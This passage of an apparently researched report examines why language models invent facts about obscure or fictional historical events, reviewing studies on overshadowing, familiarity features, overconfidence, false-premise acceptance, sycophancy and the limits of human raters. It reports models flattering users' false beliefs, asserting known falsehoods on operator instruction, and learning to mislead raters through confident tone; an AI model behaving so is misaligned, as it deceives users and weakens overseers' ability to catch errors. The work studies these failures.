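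To measure the effect, Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch on artificial statements. This let them control how often each statement appeared and exclude false statements from the training text. The statements came in pairs that shared most of their words, as "Happy New Year" and "Happy Groundhog Day" share an opening. One member of each pair appeared between 2 and 100 times as often as the other. After training, the researchers gave the model the beginning of the rarer statement and counted how often it produced the ending of the common one. The results followed a simple formula:

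R = α log(P ÷ P₀)

R is the rate of these errors divided by the rate at which the model completes the common statement correctly. P is the number of times the common statement appears for each appearance of the rare one, and α and P₀ are constants that the researchers fitted to the data. Each tenfold increase in P adds the same amount to R, so a change from 5:1 to 50:1 raises R by as much as a change from 10:1 to 100:1. The formula also worked for models that the team fine-tuned on ordinary sentences about invented facts. Its predictions of the error rate were off by an average of 8.0 percent of the actual rate.

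The rate also rose as the whole prompt got longer relative to its distinctive part. A long question that differs from a famous case by one word is therefore riskier than a short one. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o about a dead cat in Schrödinger's box, it correctly said the cat had no chance of being alive. When they put the word "dead" in a longer description, it said the chance was 50 percent, which is the answer to the famous thought experiment, where the cat starts out alive.

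Larger models made more of these errors, which seems to conflict with Smith and colleagues' finding that larger models give better references. Both results can be right, because a larger model may learn more of the rare facts overall and still give the common one when two facts have nearly the same wording. But the artificial statements were strings of randomly chosen tokens, without the meaning that might help a model keep two real events apart. Zhang and colleagues also couldn't count the competing facts in the training text of commercial models such as GPT-4o.

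When a model has learned a rare fact but suppresses it, a different way of choosing the words of its answer can sometimes recover the fact. Zhang and colleagues' method hides words in the question to find those the model gives too little weight, then favours answers that depend on them. On their questions about time, it raised the accuracy of Llama-2-7b-chat from 41.4 to 65.0 percent. The method would not help with Dock Hill, because there is no fact to recover.

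Overshadowing does not explain every false attribution. When Gemini credited a passage from *Mein Kampf* to Liddell Hart, it replaced a very famous book with a much less famous one.

### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

If a model has an internal sign that it lacks a fact, developers could in principle train it to act on that sign. Researchers look for such signs in the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes for each token of text. One tool is a sparse autoencoder, a separate program that breaks each list into a few "features" from a large set. Many features correspond to something recognisable, such as a topic or a tone.

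In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues searched for features that separate familiar names from unfamiliar ones. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. The researchers discarded the names in between. They then compared how often each feature was active on known and unknown names.

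Some features were active almost exclusively on one group, and the best of them worked for all four kinds of name. One was active on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine". Another was active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The last two names are encouraging for cases like Dock Hill because they show that the feature can detect an unfamiliar combination of familiar words. But the researchers did not test historical events.

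They next altered the features while the chat version of the smaller model, with 2 billion parameters, answered 100 questions about unknown names. When they switched on the "unknown" feature, the model declined almost every question, and it also declined one about a well-known basketball player. When they changed the model so that it could no longer represent the "unknown" feature, it declined far less often than before the change. Switching on the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, but in one example it led the model to invent an answer to a question about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. The unaltered model had declined to answer that question.

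The features seem to control whether the model looks up stored facts. Gemma gathers the parts of a name at the name's last token, and later components extract facts from that position and pass them to the end of the prompt. Switching on the "unknown" feature made these later components draw less on the name, even when the name was familiar. The "known" feature had the opposite effect, which may be why the altered model answered about Wilson Brown.

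The features the researchers had found in the base model also affected refusals in the chat model. This suggests that post-training connected an existing sign of unfamiliarity to refusal. The same patterns appeared in a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B, with weaker effects.

What the model says does not reliably reflect this sign. When the researchers asked the 2-billion-parameter Gemma whether it was sure it knew a name, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. They also looked for a feature that predicted errors in the answers a Gemma chat model gave. The best feature would rank a random correct answer and a random incorrect one in the right order about 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. It was also active on news sentences about unexplained fires and undisclosed medical conditions, so it probably responds to the general idea of something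 unknown.

Anthropic found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its commercial models. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how features in the model influence one another. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains that such work is necessary because models learn their own strategies in training, and developers do not understand most of them. According to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, Claude declined unfamiliar questions by default. VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks* quotes a passage from the research saying that features for known things suppress this default and so allow an answer. IBM reports that Claude at first declined to answer about Michael Batkin, an invented person, but stopped declining when the researchers added signals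 of familiarity.

This mechanism is weakest for half-familiar names, because a feature can recognise a name even if the model hasn't learned the fact in question. VentureBeat describes hallucinations that occur when recognising a name turns off the refusal, even though the model lacks the information to answer accurately. ht0324's blog review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives the example of Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher whose name may be familiar enough to turn off the refusal.

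History is full of such cases. For example, a model may have learned about a well-documented king but not the name of his physician. The king's name would tend to suppress a refusal, whereas a completely unknown name might have prompted one. Ferrando and colleagues discarded the half-known names, so their results cannot show how common this is.

### Confidence in an answer

Another possible sign is the probability a model assigns to the words of its own answer. In Ni and colleagues' tests, this probability averaged 0.765 for wrong answers across six models. It may be this high partly because they averaged it over all the tokens in each answer. Once a model has written the first part of a surname, the rest is easy to predict, even if the surname is wrong.

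For songs and films, ChatGPT was also more confident in a wrong answer if the answer and the subject often appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. For example, it may confidently name a film's producer when asked for its director. After controlling for the popularity of the answer and of the subject, the correlation was 0.66 for songs and 0.50 for films, but only 0.04 for birthplaces. When Ni and colleagues used popularity data to adjust the models' confidence, average confidence in wrong answers fell to 0.254. These data came from outside the models, although the researchers also tried having the models estimate popularity themselves.

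A model can also assess an answer after giving it. In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues introduced a method for this called P(True). The researcher shows the model a question and a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is correct, and records the probability the model assigns to the word "true". *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) describes the method and tests it on recent models.

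Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested this on six models with multiple-choice questions from 57 academic subjects. They sorted the assessments by confidence and calculated the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The gap was smaller in all six base models than in their chat versions. For Llama 3.1 70B, it was about 3 percentage points in the base model and 11 in the chat model. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, it rose from 4 to 32 points. When the chat models stated a percentage in words, the gap grew to at least 41 points for every one.

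The same team found that a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. They placed identical answers either in the model's earlier reply or in the user's message, and asked the model how likely each was to be correct. Every model was more confident when the answer appeared in its own reply. The average difference was 16 percentage points with P(True), 18 when the model stated a percentage, and 27 when it chose from a scale of phrases such as "low" and "very high".

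The researchers call this ownership bias. However, they presented all four options for each question in turn as the model's own answer, so the model would not have chosen most of them. Its confidence rose because of the answer's position in the conversation.

A student who asks "How sure are you?" right after the Dock Hill answer is therefore likely to get an overconfident reply. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting the model's answer as if the user had written it, which brought the model's confidence closer to its accuracy. They tested this only on multiple-choice questions, and a model that is less confident in a user's claim may still not contradict it.

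### Repeated samples, and errors that persist

Users can look for signs of guessing by asking a model the same question several times. Chat programs normally choose words with some randomness, so a model that is guessing may give a different answer each time, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Adam Kalai's birthday. If a student asked about the Dock Hill strike in ten separate conversations, the model might say it began in 1889 in some, 1893 in others and 1902 in the rest. A date that stayed the same would be better evidence that the model had learned it.

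The method works best on details that could take many values. The year of a strike could easily vary from answer to answer, but a wage cut and replacement workers are likely details for any strike, so a model could invent them in all ten answers. Wrong birthplaces that cluster on a few large cities could pass the test for the same reason, but Ni and colleagues did not test this because they took only one answer per question.

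Overshadowing creates a related problem, because repeated answers may agree on the common fact. When Zhang and colleagues had Llama-2-7b-chat produce several answers and select the most consistent one, its accuracy on their artificial questions fell from 20.8 to 16.4 percent. *Large Language Models Hallucination*, a survey by Alansari and Luqman (2025), likewise concludes that consistency checks do poorly on subtle factual errors and that uncertainty-based checks often miss confident ones.

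Rewording a question can reveal errors that repeating it would miss. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) use rewording to separate errors that persist however the model is run from those that do not. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B factual questions without giving the models access to documents. For each question, they tried up to 30 paraphrases, several sets of instructions and five settings for the randomness of the output.

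If any attempt produced the right answer, the researchers called the original error a semantic illusion. The term comes from a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, which people answer with "two" even though they know it was Noah. If every attempt produced a confident wrong answer, the researchers called the error a confabulation. If no attempt was right but at least one expressed doubt, they recorded uncertainty and did not count the error as a hallucination.

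With ten paraphrases and instructions that asked only for an answer, 62 percent of the errors were semantic illusions and 36 percent were confabulations. Seven existing methods that use signs of uncertainty corrected an average of about 30 percent of the semantic illusions, but only 4 percent of the confabulations. Methods that compare repeated answers worked best for semantic illusions. For confabulations, signals from inside the model were more useful than its wording. Methods that supplied outside information did better still, correcting about 20 percent of the confabulations.

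Kim and colleagues treat a single correct answer as evidence that the model can reach the relevant knowledge. That standard is too lenient for many historical questions. A model that guesses the year of the charter at random from the twelve-year reign has a 58 percent chance of being right at least once in ten independent attempts, and a 93 percent chance in thirty. Even for the semantic illusions, typically only 17 percent of paraphrases produced the right answer from Gemma and 13 percent from Llama. Some of these correct answers may have been lucky guesses, in which case the 36 percent is an underestimate of how often the models lacked the fact.

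Rarity may also matter less for errors on facts that a model can recall. *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts* (2024) describes 200 such errors, sorted by hand into uncertain replies, irrelevant information and wrong names. The kind of error had no significant correlation with the subject's popularity on Wikipedia. A wider analysis found only a weak tendency for errors to be more common on less popular knowledge.

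Kim and colleagues also instructed the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain. The share of errors they classed as confabulations fell from 36 to 4 percent, and the share classed as uncertainty rose from 2 to 32 percent. The models could therefore be brought to express doubt in most cases where they had never produced the right answer, though a single expression of doubt across all the attempts was enough to change the label. On average, the seven detection methods missed half of the remaining confabulations. The labels cover only questions that the model had first answered wrongly, so they do not show how many correct answers the instruction would replace with "I don't know".

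## Why models go along with a false example in the question

The Dock Hill miners' strike is an invented event. If a student asks a chat model whether it happened, the model can correctly answer "no". If she asks when it ended, any date would be false, so to answer correctly the model has to say that the strike never happened.

Linguists call the assumption behind such a question a presupposition. Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, give the example of Peter, who wrongly believes that France has a king and asks Mary how old the king is. If Mary makes up an answer, such as "65", Peter will think she believes there is a king too. Listeners who are unsure often accept a presupposition without comment, which linguists call accommodation. This is usually harmless because most presuppositions are true. Most people who mention their sister, for example,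 do have one. Contradicting people is also socially awkward, because it points out that they were wrong.

Even "no" can leave a presupposition in place. If the student asks whether the Dock Hill strike ended in 1894 and the model answers "no", she will probably assume that it ended in some other year.

A base model could learn to go along with a false example by predicting text. People seldom ask when a strike ended unless there was one, so in books and on web pages a date usually follows such a question. Preference training may strengthen this tendency if raters prefer answers that agree with the user. Or the model may be unable to tell an invented strike from a real but obscure one.

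### One invented name, four kinds of question

Jung and Gonen designed PhantomBench, the source of the Dock Hill strike, to compare questions that ask whether something exists with questions that assume it does. They started from 17 sets of real names and terms and produced 62,411 invented ones. Of these, 36,901 are technical terms from medicine, science and law, and the rest are names of events, creative works and places. (The paper gives the number of names as 25,890, but its categories add up to 25,510, which is also the figure that fits the total.)

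Their software invented technical terms by replacing half the words of a real term, sometimes with a blend of two other words. "Nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry". It invented events by finding short patterns that recur in one category of names, such as "Battle for", and joining each to a rarer word or phrase from the same category. Dock Hill is one of 1,854 names categorised as social issues, and another 1,168 are categorised as historical events. The researchers then searched for each name in Dolma, a collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens from web pages, academic papers, books and encyclopedias. They tried four ways of capitalising the name and discarded it if any appeared.

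They put each name into four kinds of question. For an event, the existence question might be "Is this a real event?" and the meaning question might be "What do you know about this event?" The other two were about when and where it took place.

Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each reply abstained. Abstaining includes admitting ignorance, denying that the thing exists, asking for more context, or suggesting that the user has misspelled something. The hallucination rate is the share of replies that did not abstain. Four people also labelled a sample of 120 replies, and Gemini agreed with them at least as well as they agreed with one another.

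Abstentions counted this broadly include some errors. Jung and Gonen checked 64 abstentions by hand and found that 11 contained a false claim about something related. Asked about the invented "Delta Air train crash", Qwen 3 8B correctly replied that there was no well-documented event of that name, but then described a Delta plane supposedly grounded by a derailment near Atlanta in 2017. Jung and Gonen's more detailed classification also counts a reply as an abstention if it avoids the requested detail but treats the subject as real. "No end date is recorded for the Dock Hill strike" would be an example. The published rates may therefore understate how often models accept a false premise.

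### What the models accepted

Six widely used open models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, answered questions about every name. Their average hallucination rate was 16.2 percent for questions about existence, 22.0 percent for dates, 28.7 percent for places, and 33.4 percent for meaning.

Gemma 3 12B had an overall rate of 73.3 percent, compared with 7.3 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. Llama's low rate is less impressive because the model also abstained comparatively often on well-known things that exist.

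Jung and Gonen conclude that models are more likely to invent information when a question presupposes that the thing exists. The averages support this, but presupposition can't be the only influence. "What is X?" presupposes no more than "When did X happen?", but it produced more hallucinations. Llama 3.1 8B treated invented things as real in 10.0 percent of its replies about existence and 1.4 percent of its replies about dates. The researchers suggest that the type of detail also matters, because a date has to be specific, while a question about meaning can be answered vaguely in many ways.

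More models answered questions about a smaller set of 1,200 names, with 100 from each category of events, works and places. The table gives hallucination rates in percent.

| Model | Is it real? | What is it? | When? | Where? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.4 | 7.9 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 8.0 | 23.9 | 16.0 | 36.2 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 3.5 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 16.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 8.0 | 23.5 | 33.4 | 43.1 |
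| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5 | 86.0 | 77.3 | 85.2 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4.7 | 61.5 | 56.2 | 80.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22.3 | 33.7 | 37.2 | 40.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.3 | 28.6 | 33.3 | 36.2 |

The effect of the question is clearest in GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI. It treated 4.7 percent of the names as real when asked whether they existed, and 80.4 percent when asked where they were. So it treated at least three-quarters of the names as real in one conversation but not in the other. A user who first asked whether an event happened would have avoided most of these errors.

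The same advice would have helped much less with Gemini 2.5 Pro. It accepted 29.3 percent of the names even when asked whether they existed, and not many more when the question assumed they did. But with technical terms, its acceptance rate rose from 2.8 percent when asked whether they existed to 35.0 percent when asked what they meant. Gemini's errors about names therefore seem to come more from failing to recognise that the names were invented than from going along with the question.

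The larger models in the table did worse. Averaged over the four kinds of question, the Qwen 3 models' rate fell from 27.5 percent at 1.7 billion parameters to 9.9 percent at 14 billion, then rose to 27.0 percent at 32 billion. Llama's rate rose from 5.1 percent at 8 billion to 21.0 percent at 70 billion, though it hardly changed on existence questions. A larger model may recognise more of the words in an invented name, which could weaken the internal signs of unfamiliarity that Ferrando and colleagues found, but Jung and Gonen did not test this. Smith and colleagues found that larger models were better at a different task, recalling real references.

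Jung and Gonen also report that models trained to reason at length hallucinated more than others, but that GPT-OSS did better with medium reasoning than with low. The second comparison is unreliable because the researchers left out replies that the model didn't finish. With medium reasoning, it often ran out of space before it reached an answer, and it completed only 48 to 60 percent of its replies about the meaning, date and place of these names.

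### Invented historical events

On average, the six open models accepted 16.8 percent of the 1,168 invented historical events when asked whether they existed, 33.1 percent when asked what they meant, 28.0 percent when asked when they happened, and 34.3 percent when asked where. The first two rates are close to those for the whole benchmark, and the last two are about six points higher. When asked where the events took place, Gemma 3 12B accepted 87 percent of them and Qwen 2.5 7B accepted 11 percent.

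The social issues, which include Dock Hill, show a different pattern. The average was 19.9 percent for questions about whether an event happened and 19.5 percent for questions about when it happened, so a question with a false premise is not always riskier than a neutral one. The averages were higher for questions about meaning (34.0 percent) and place (27.5 percent).

The quality of the invented names limits what these figures can show. One invented historical event is the "Hama Battle of Fort", which hardly sounds like the name of a battle. Two people rated a sample of the invented names as significantly less specific than rare real ones, at 2.64 against 3.62 on a five-point scale. Models may reject garbled names more easily than convincing ones, in which case the rates are too low. Other names may be too close to real ones. Jung and Gonen illustrate their method with "Battle for Wagner",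 and a model could sensibly guess that this meant the battles for Fort Wagner in the American Civil War.

Models also tended to treat invented things like rare real ones. Jung and Gonen compared abstention rates across 64 combinations of model, kind of question and set of names or terms. Rates for invented things had a correlation of 0.755 with rates for real things that appeared at most 15 times in Dolma, but only 0.322 with rates for real things that appeared at least 500 times.

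They conclude that invented names can stand in for rare real ones in research on hallucination. This is reasonable for studying abstention, but the correlation doesn't measure accuracy, since an answer about a real strike may be true. The correlation also points to a drawback, because a model that usually declines to discuss the Dock Hill strike will probably also decline to discuss a real strike that left few traces, which is the kind of event a historian might need help with.

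### Newer models

The most recent models in PhantomBench date from 2025. Some later models challenge bad questions more often, at least when the questions make no sense. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* describes results from BullshitBench, a test made of such questions. Before the third quarter of 2025, models from every vendor accepted the nonsense at least half the time. Late that year, first Claude Sonnet and then Claude Opus began to object more than 70 percent of the time.

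Arena, a company that ranks models by users' votes, found that Claude 4.5 and 4.6 models did far better than other developers' models on the second version of the test, which has 100 questions. It suggests that specific training choices explain the gap. For most other model families, extended reasoning made the results worse.

The test covers five fields, none of them history, and it uses nonsensical questions rather than plausible inventions. A model can sometimes reject a nonsensical question by working out that its parts do not fit together. The Dock Hill strike is invented but plausible, so the model would have to notice that it has no information about the strike and treat that as a reason for doubt. Training on nonsense may encourage this, but the test does not measure it.

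Newer models do not always abstain more often than their predecessors. According to Anthropic, its Mythos 5.1 model abstains less often than Mythos 5 on closed-book factual questions. It gives more correct answers and also more incorrect ones, and its net score is slightly lower.

### Does the model know better?

A test of false premises is more informative if researchers know whether the model has learned the relevant fact. Lachenmaier and colleagues set up such a test using the positions of four German parties before the 2024 European election. They took the positions from the Wahl-O-Mat, a federal agency's voting-advice tool, in which the parties themselves had said whether they agreed with each of 38 political claims.

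For each position, the researchers asked whether the party held it (correct answer "yes") and whether the party held the opposite view (correct answer "no"). They asked each question three times, so a model could give up to six correct answers. They then asked questions that presupposed the party held the opposite view, such as whether voters had discovered that the conservative CDU/CSU favoured replacing the euro with a German currency. Seven people judged whether the replies accepted the false premise, rejected it or were unclear. An admission of ignorance counted as a rejection.

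GPT-4o accepted the false premise in 41.4 percent of its replies and rejected it in 38.1 percent. Mistral 7B accepted it in 64.1 percent and rejected it in 10.4 percent. Llama 3 8B's replies were usually vague, and only 20.7 percent clearly rejected the premise.

Models accept false premises partly because they lack the relevant knowledge. When GPT-4o answered at most one of the six direct questions correctly, it accepted the false premise on all three attempts in 85.4 percent of cases. But even when it answered all six correctly, it rejected the premise on all three attempts in only 52.7 percent of cases. Guessing would produce six correct answers less than 2 percent of the time, so luck cannot explain many of these cases. GPT-4o could state the party's position but did not use it consistently when a question assumed the opposite.

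GPT-4o was also more accurate when it should agree than when it should disagree. It correctly answered 89.5 percent of the direct questions that called for agreement and 63.6 percent of those that called for disagreement. Lachenmaier and colleagues compare this to the way people avoid contradicting one another to spare feelings. The comparison describes the behaviour well, but their experiment cannot show what caused it, because they tested only finished chat models.

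The topic also mattered. GPT-4o was more likely to reject false claims about the far-right AfD than about other parties, even when its answers to the direct questions suggested weak knowledge. The researchers suggest that it may be imitating people, who more readily challenge claims about controversial subjects. If so, models might be less likely to reject a false premise about an obscure strike than one about a notorious regime.

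### Agreement at the expense of truth

Sycophancy is agreement with the user at the expense of truth. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) measures it as the probability that a model endorses a false belief conveyed by the prompt, whether the user states the belief or implies it in the wording of a question. This definition excludes errors that the model would make even if the prompt conveyed no belief. Many of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers about invented names do not fit the definition. GPT-OSS's answers about where invented events took place mostly do, because the model had expressed doubt about the same names in reply to a neutral question.

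The best-known evidence that raters reward sycophancy comes from Sharma and colleagues (2023), who analysed comparisons that Anthropic had collected from human raters. According to Shapira and colleagues, the raters were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs, even after the analysis controlled for truthfulness and other qualities. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) adds that training a model to score highly on a reward model sometimes sacrificed truth for agreement. It also notes that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering.

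Raters may favour agreement because they like an answer that seems supportive, even if they do not share the user's belief, or because they hold the same mistaken belief themselves. Shapira and colleagues expect the bias to be strongest when one person both writes the question and rates the answers, but they have not tested this. A correction would probably annoy a rater who believes in the Dock Hill strike and asks about it. A rater who has never heard of the strike has no belief to defend but may still prefer the friendlier answer.

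The same team tested whether publicly available reward models had learned the bias. They added a wrong suggestion from the user, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", to questions about trivia and common misconceptions. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the suggestion and 64 that corrected it. The reward models gave the endorsements a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts.

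The reward models favoured the correction on most prompts, so *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate model safety, warns against reading the work as proof that RLHF always increases sycophancy. Whether sycophancy increases or decreases depends on the bias in the comparisons. But the questions came from standard sets whose answers appear in many texts, so a reward model had a fair chance of recognising the truth. That chance would be much lower for a niche claim, so agreement and tone might influence the score more.

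### A test that could separate the causes

No experiment described so far fully separates ignorance, accommodation and sycophancy for historical events. An experiment designed to do this would include both invented strikes and real strikes that few texts mention. Researchers would ask a model about each strike in four separate conversations. In the first, the user would ask neutrally whether the strike happened. In the second, she would ask when it ended. In the third, she would say she was sure the strike had happened and then ask when it ended. In the fourth, she would say she suspected the strike was invented and then ask the same question.

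| Result | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- |
| The model affirms invented strikes even in reply to the neutral question | It cannot tell them from real ones |
| It doubts them in reply to the neutral question but supplies an end date, whatever the user's attitude | It accommodates the presupposition |
| It supplies an end date more often to the user who is sure than to the one who is suspicious | Sycophancy |
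| It doubts the real strikes just as often as the invented ones | Its doubts reflect general caution, not knowledge of which strikes are real |

*EvalSafetyGap* recommends changing the user's stated position as one control. It also recommends measuring agreement and correctness separately, since a response can be polite or express uncertainty without endorsing a false premise. Running the same questions before and after preference training would show whether the training made the model more responsive to the user's attitude. A base model might need the questions in a different format, such as an interview transcript.

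### Requests for a false account

Some users go further than assuming a falsehood and ask the model to argue for it. Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Historical Truth*, tested this with HistoricalMisinfo, a set of 500 contested events from 45 countries. For each event they wrote one account based on mainstream scholarship and one revisionist account, a documented distortion promoted by a government or ideological movement. They turned every event into 11 tasks, such as answering a plain question, writing a museum label or checking a claim. Five models did the tasks, and three other models judged which account each reply was closer to.

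When the prompts asked for accurate information, the judges classified between 10.6 percent (Grok-3-mini) and 31.6 percent (Mistral 7B) of the replies as closer to the revisionist account. Most of these replies softened or left out the worst facts, or treated the two accounts as equally valid. Outright endorsement was less common, although the paper reports its share inconsistently, as below 1 percent of the non-factual replies in one place and as 1.6 to 16.2 percent in another.

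The researchers then asked for the revisionist version directly. For instance, they might request a social media post defending a country against "false accusations" about an event. The rates rose to between 80.7 percent for GPT-4.1-mini and 96.9 percent for Mistral 7B. These figures are approximate. Two of the judges' scores for Qwen3-32B match their scores for Mistral 7B to two decimal places, which suggests a copying error. The judges also agreed on only 78 percent of their basic classifications, and no professional historians helped write the accounts or assess the replies.

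The increase is still far too large for these problems to explain. What it shows is less clear, because a model that writes a one-sided post on request is following an instruction. A teacher might want such a post for a lesson on propaganda. The replies are most worrying when the user believes the accusations are false and takes the model's fluent defence as confirmation.

HistoricalMisinfo also provides little evidence about niche claims, because its events are contested rather than obscure and many have been written about extensively. Still, with neutral prompts the rates were lowest for tasks such as checking facts and writing textbook chapters, and highest for social media posts, museum labels and debate arguments. The debate task is hard to score because it requires arguments for both sides. But the difference between checking a claim and writing a post about it resembles the difference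 in PhantomBench between asking whether an event happened and asking for its details.

Ortu and colleagues suggest that a model may also be less likely to repeat a distortion if its training text contains extensive records of the event or explicit rebuttals. Iran, Estonia, Guinea and Croatia had the highest rates, at 35 percent or more, while Germany and Russia had low rates. But the researchers did not count the relevant documents, and some of the countries contributed only a few events.

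The five models in HistoricalMisinfo are small or medium-sized and no longer current, but more recent models can also assert falsehoods on request. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is more likely than other recent Claude models to follow system prompt instructions to assert claims it knows to be false, if it judges them unlikely to do much harm. The operator of a service writes the system prompt, and the user usually cannot see it, so a student using the service could receive a false account of an event without asking for one.

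## What human raters can and cannot catch

Preference training relies on raters' choices between answers, so it can discourage a false claim only if raters notice that the claim is false. The detection rate is the share of false statements that a rater recognises as false. It may be close to 100 percent for wrong sums, but for a claim about a labour strike that never happened, it depends on what the rater already knows, what she can look up and how much time she has.

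### What the job involves

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI organised this work for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The company hired 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test to rank alternative answers to each prompt, then trained a reward model on their rankings for about 33,000 prompts. Open questions made up 12.4 percent of the prompts from customers, so the contractors ranked answers to perhaps 4,000 such questions, on whatever subjects the customers had raised.

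InstructGPT was more truthful than GPT-3, the model OpenAI started from, but the measured gains were on answers that are easy to check. When an answer was supposed to draw only on a text in the prompt, as a summary does, InstructGPT added invented information 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. A contractor can find such inventions by comparing the answer with the text. InstructGPT also gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions that many web pages correct. A contractor checking an answer about an obscure strike has no text to compare it with and few pages to consult. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that InstructGPT still made up facts and could fail to detect a false premise.

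The wording of the instructions affects whether raters check facts. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) includes the full instructions for an experiment with paid online raters. One group scored answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Their instructions told them to imagine being the user and consider how happy they would be with each answer, but did not mention checking facts. A separate group looked for specific errors, and their instructions asked them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google.

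Raters received £0.30 for scoring a pair of answers and £0.60 for checking a pair for errors, and the median rater earned more than £13 an hour. At that rate, a typical rater would have spent less than a minute and a half scoring two answers, or less than three minutes checking both for seven or more kinds of error.

Volunteers may be even quicker. Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena compare answers from two models, and developers use their votes to rank and train models. According to *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), such feedback often comes from untrained, anonymous users who may spend only a minute on it.

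A rater can search for "Dock Hill miners' strike" in a minute. But if the search finds nothing, the rater still can't prove that the strike never happened, just as Marcyk, the Michigan librarian, could not prove that a missing article did not exist.

### Four checks that need no source

A rater without a source can still look for contradictions, anachronisms, conflicts with what she already knows, and a hesitant tone. The invented account of Dock Hill, with its mine owner Thomas Harding, would pass all four checks.

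The details of that account fit together, but less polished models do contradict themselves. Wen and colleagues describe a model that began by defending one answer to a question and ended by defending the other, and evaluators noticed the contradiction. As models get better at writing consistent prose, looking for contradictions will catch fewer false claims.

A rater can use an anachronism to spot an invented story only if they know when something began or ended. Lancaster could doubt the story about "Pretty Boy" Floyd because Floyd's date of birth is on record, but nobody has a date of birth for Thomas Harding.

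General knowledge best helps raters catch errors about famous subjects, which models get wrong least often. A false claim about a mine that few texts mention conflicts with almost nothing a rater knows, and knowing some labour history may even make the claim seem more plausible.

The rater can still judge tone, but the account states a guessed year as fact. The phrase "possibly in the 1890s" would at least have warned the rater. If the other answer in the pair says only that the model can find no such strike, both answers pass the four checks, but only the account gives the user what she asked for.

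### Confident wording

Hosking and colleagues tested how much tone affects raters. Five models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. In some cases, the researchers told the model to sound either cautious and unfamiliar with the topic or authoritative and persuasive. Raters, who could not see these instructions, marked the errors they found, and the researchers carefully checked 300 of the answers themselves. The table gives the percentage of answers with a factual error, excluding refusals.

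| Instruction to the model | Marked by raters | Found by the researchers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None about tone | 4.3 | 20.3 |
| Sound cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2 | 24.6 |

Raters marked the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, where the researchers found the most. Even if every mark was correct, the raters caught only about one in eleven of the errors in those answers, compared with about one in five when the instructions did not mention tone and more than half when the model sounded cautious. The cautious answers also contained fewer errors, apparently because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

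The researchers' own figures are not a perfect standard. They knew what they were testing, and each of the five sets of instructions (the other two varied the difficulty of the language) covered only about 60 of the 300 answers. Chance could easily explain the difference between 20.3 and 24.6 percent, but not the difference between 2.2 and 24.6 percent. These raters also had instructions to use Google, and facts about products and household tasks are usually easier to look up than those about a nineteenth-century mine.

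Raters also found it hard to separate accuracy from general quality. To test their attention, the team sometimes showed them an answer to a different prompt. These answers were irrelevant but no less accurate, yet raters marked them for factual errors more often. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a first impression of an answer and let it influence their other judgements. If so, raters would be less likely to mark errors in an account of a strike when it is fluent.

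The researchers compared the error marks with the overall scores from the other group. Refusals lowered the scores the most, and much more than factual errors did. Honest answers about niche claims may therefore score badly, because a rater may treat "I can find no such strike" as a refusal to answer a reasonable question. The instruction to sound cautious raised the share of refusals from 3.5 to 24 percent, so a model that expresses doubt more often may also refuse more often and get lower scores.

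Overall scores also rose with how assertive an answer seemed (a correlation of 0.68), although better answers may give their writers more reason to sound sure. More encouragingly, raters who had looked for specific errors gave overall scores that tracked those errors more closely. A checklist can therefore lead raters to give more weight to the errors they notice, but it does not help them notice a false detail such as an invented mine owner.

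### Planted errors

Hosking and colleagues had to estimate how many errors the answers contained. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, avoided this by planting errors. They had GPT-4 write twelve answers to each of 40 general questions, varying the length, the quality of the English and the number of factual errors, and then corrected the results by hand. The minor errors were mostly invented names and wrong numbers, so they resemble niche claims. For example, an answer about coping with stress recommended meditation with "a professional like John Zen".

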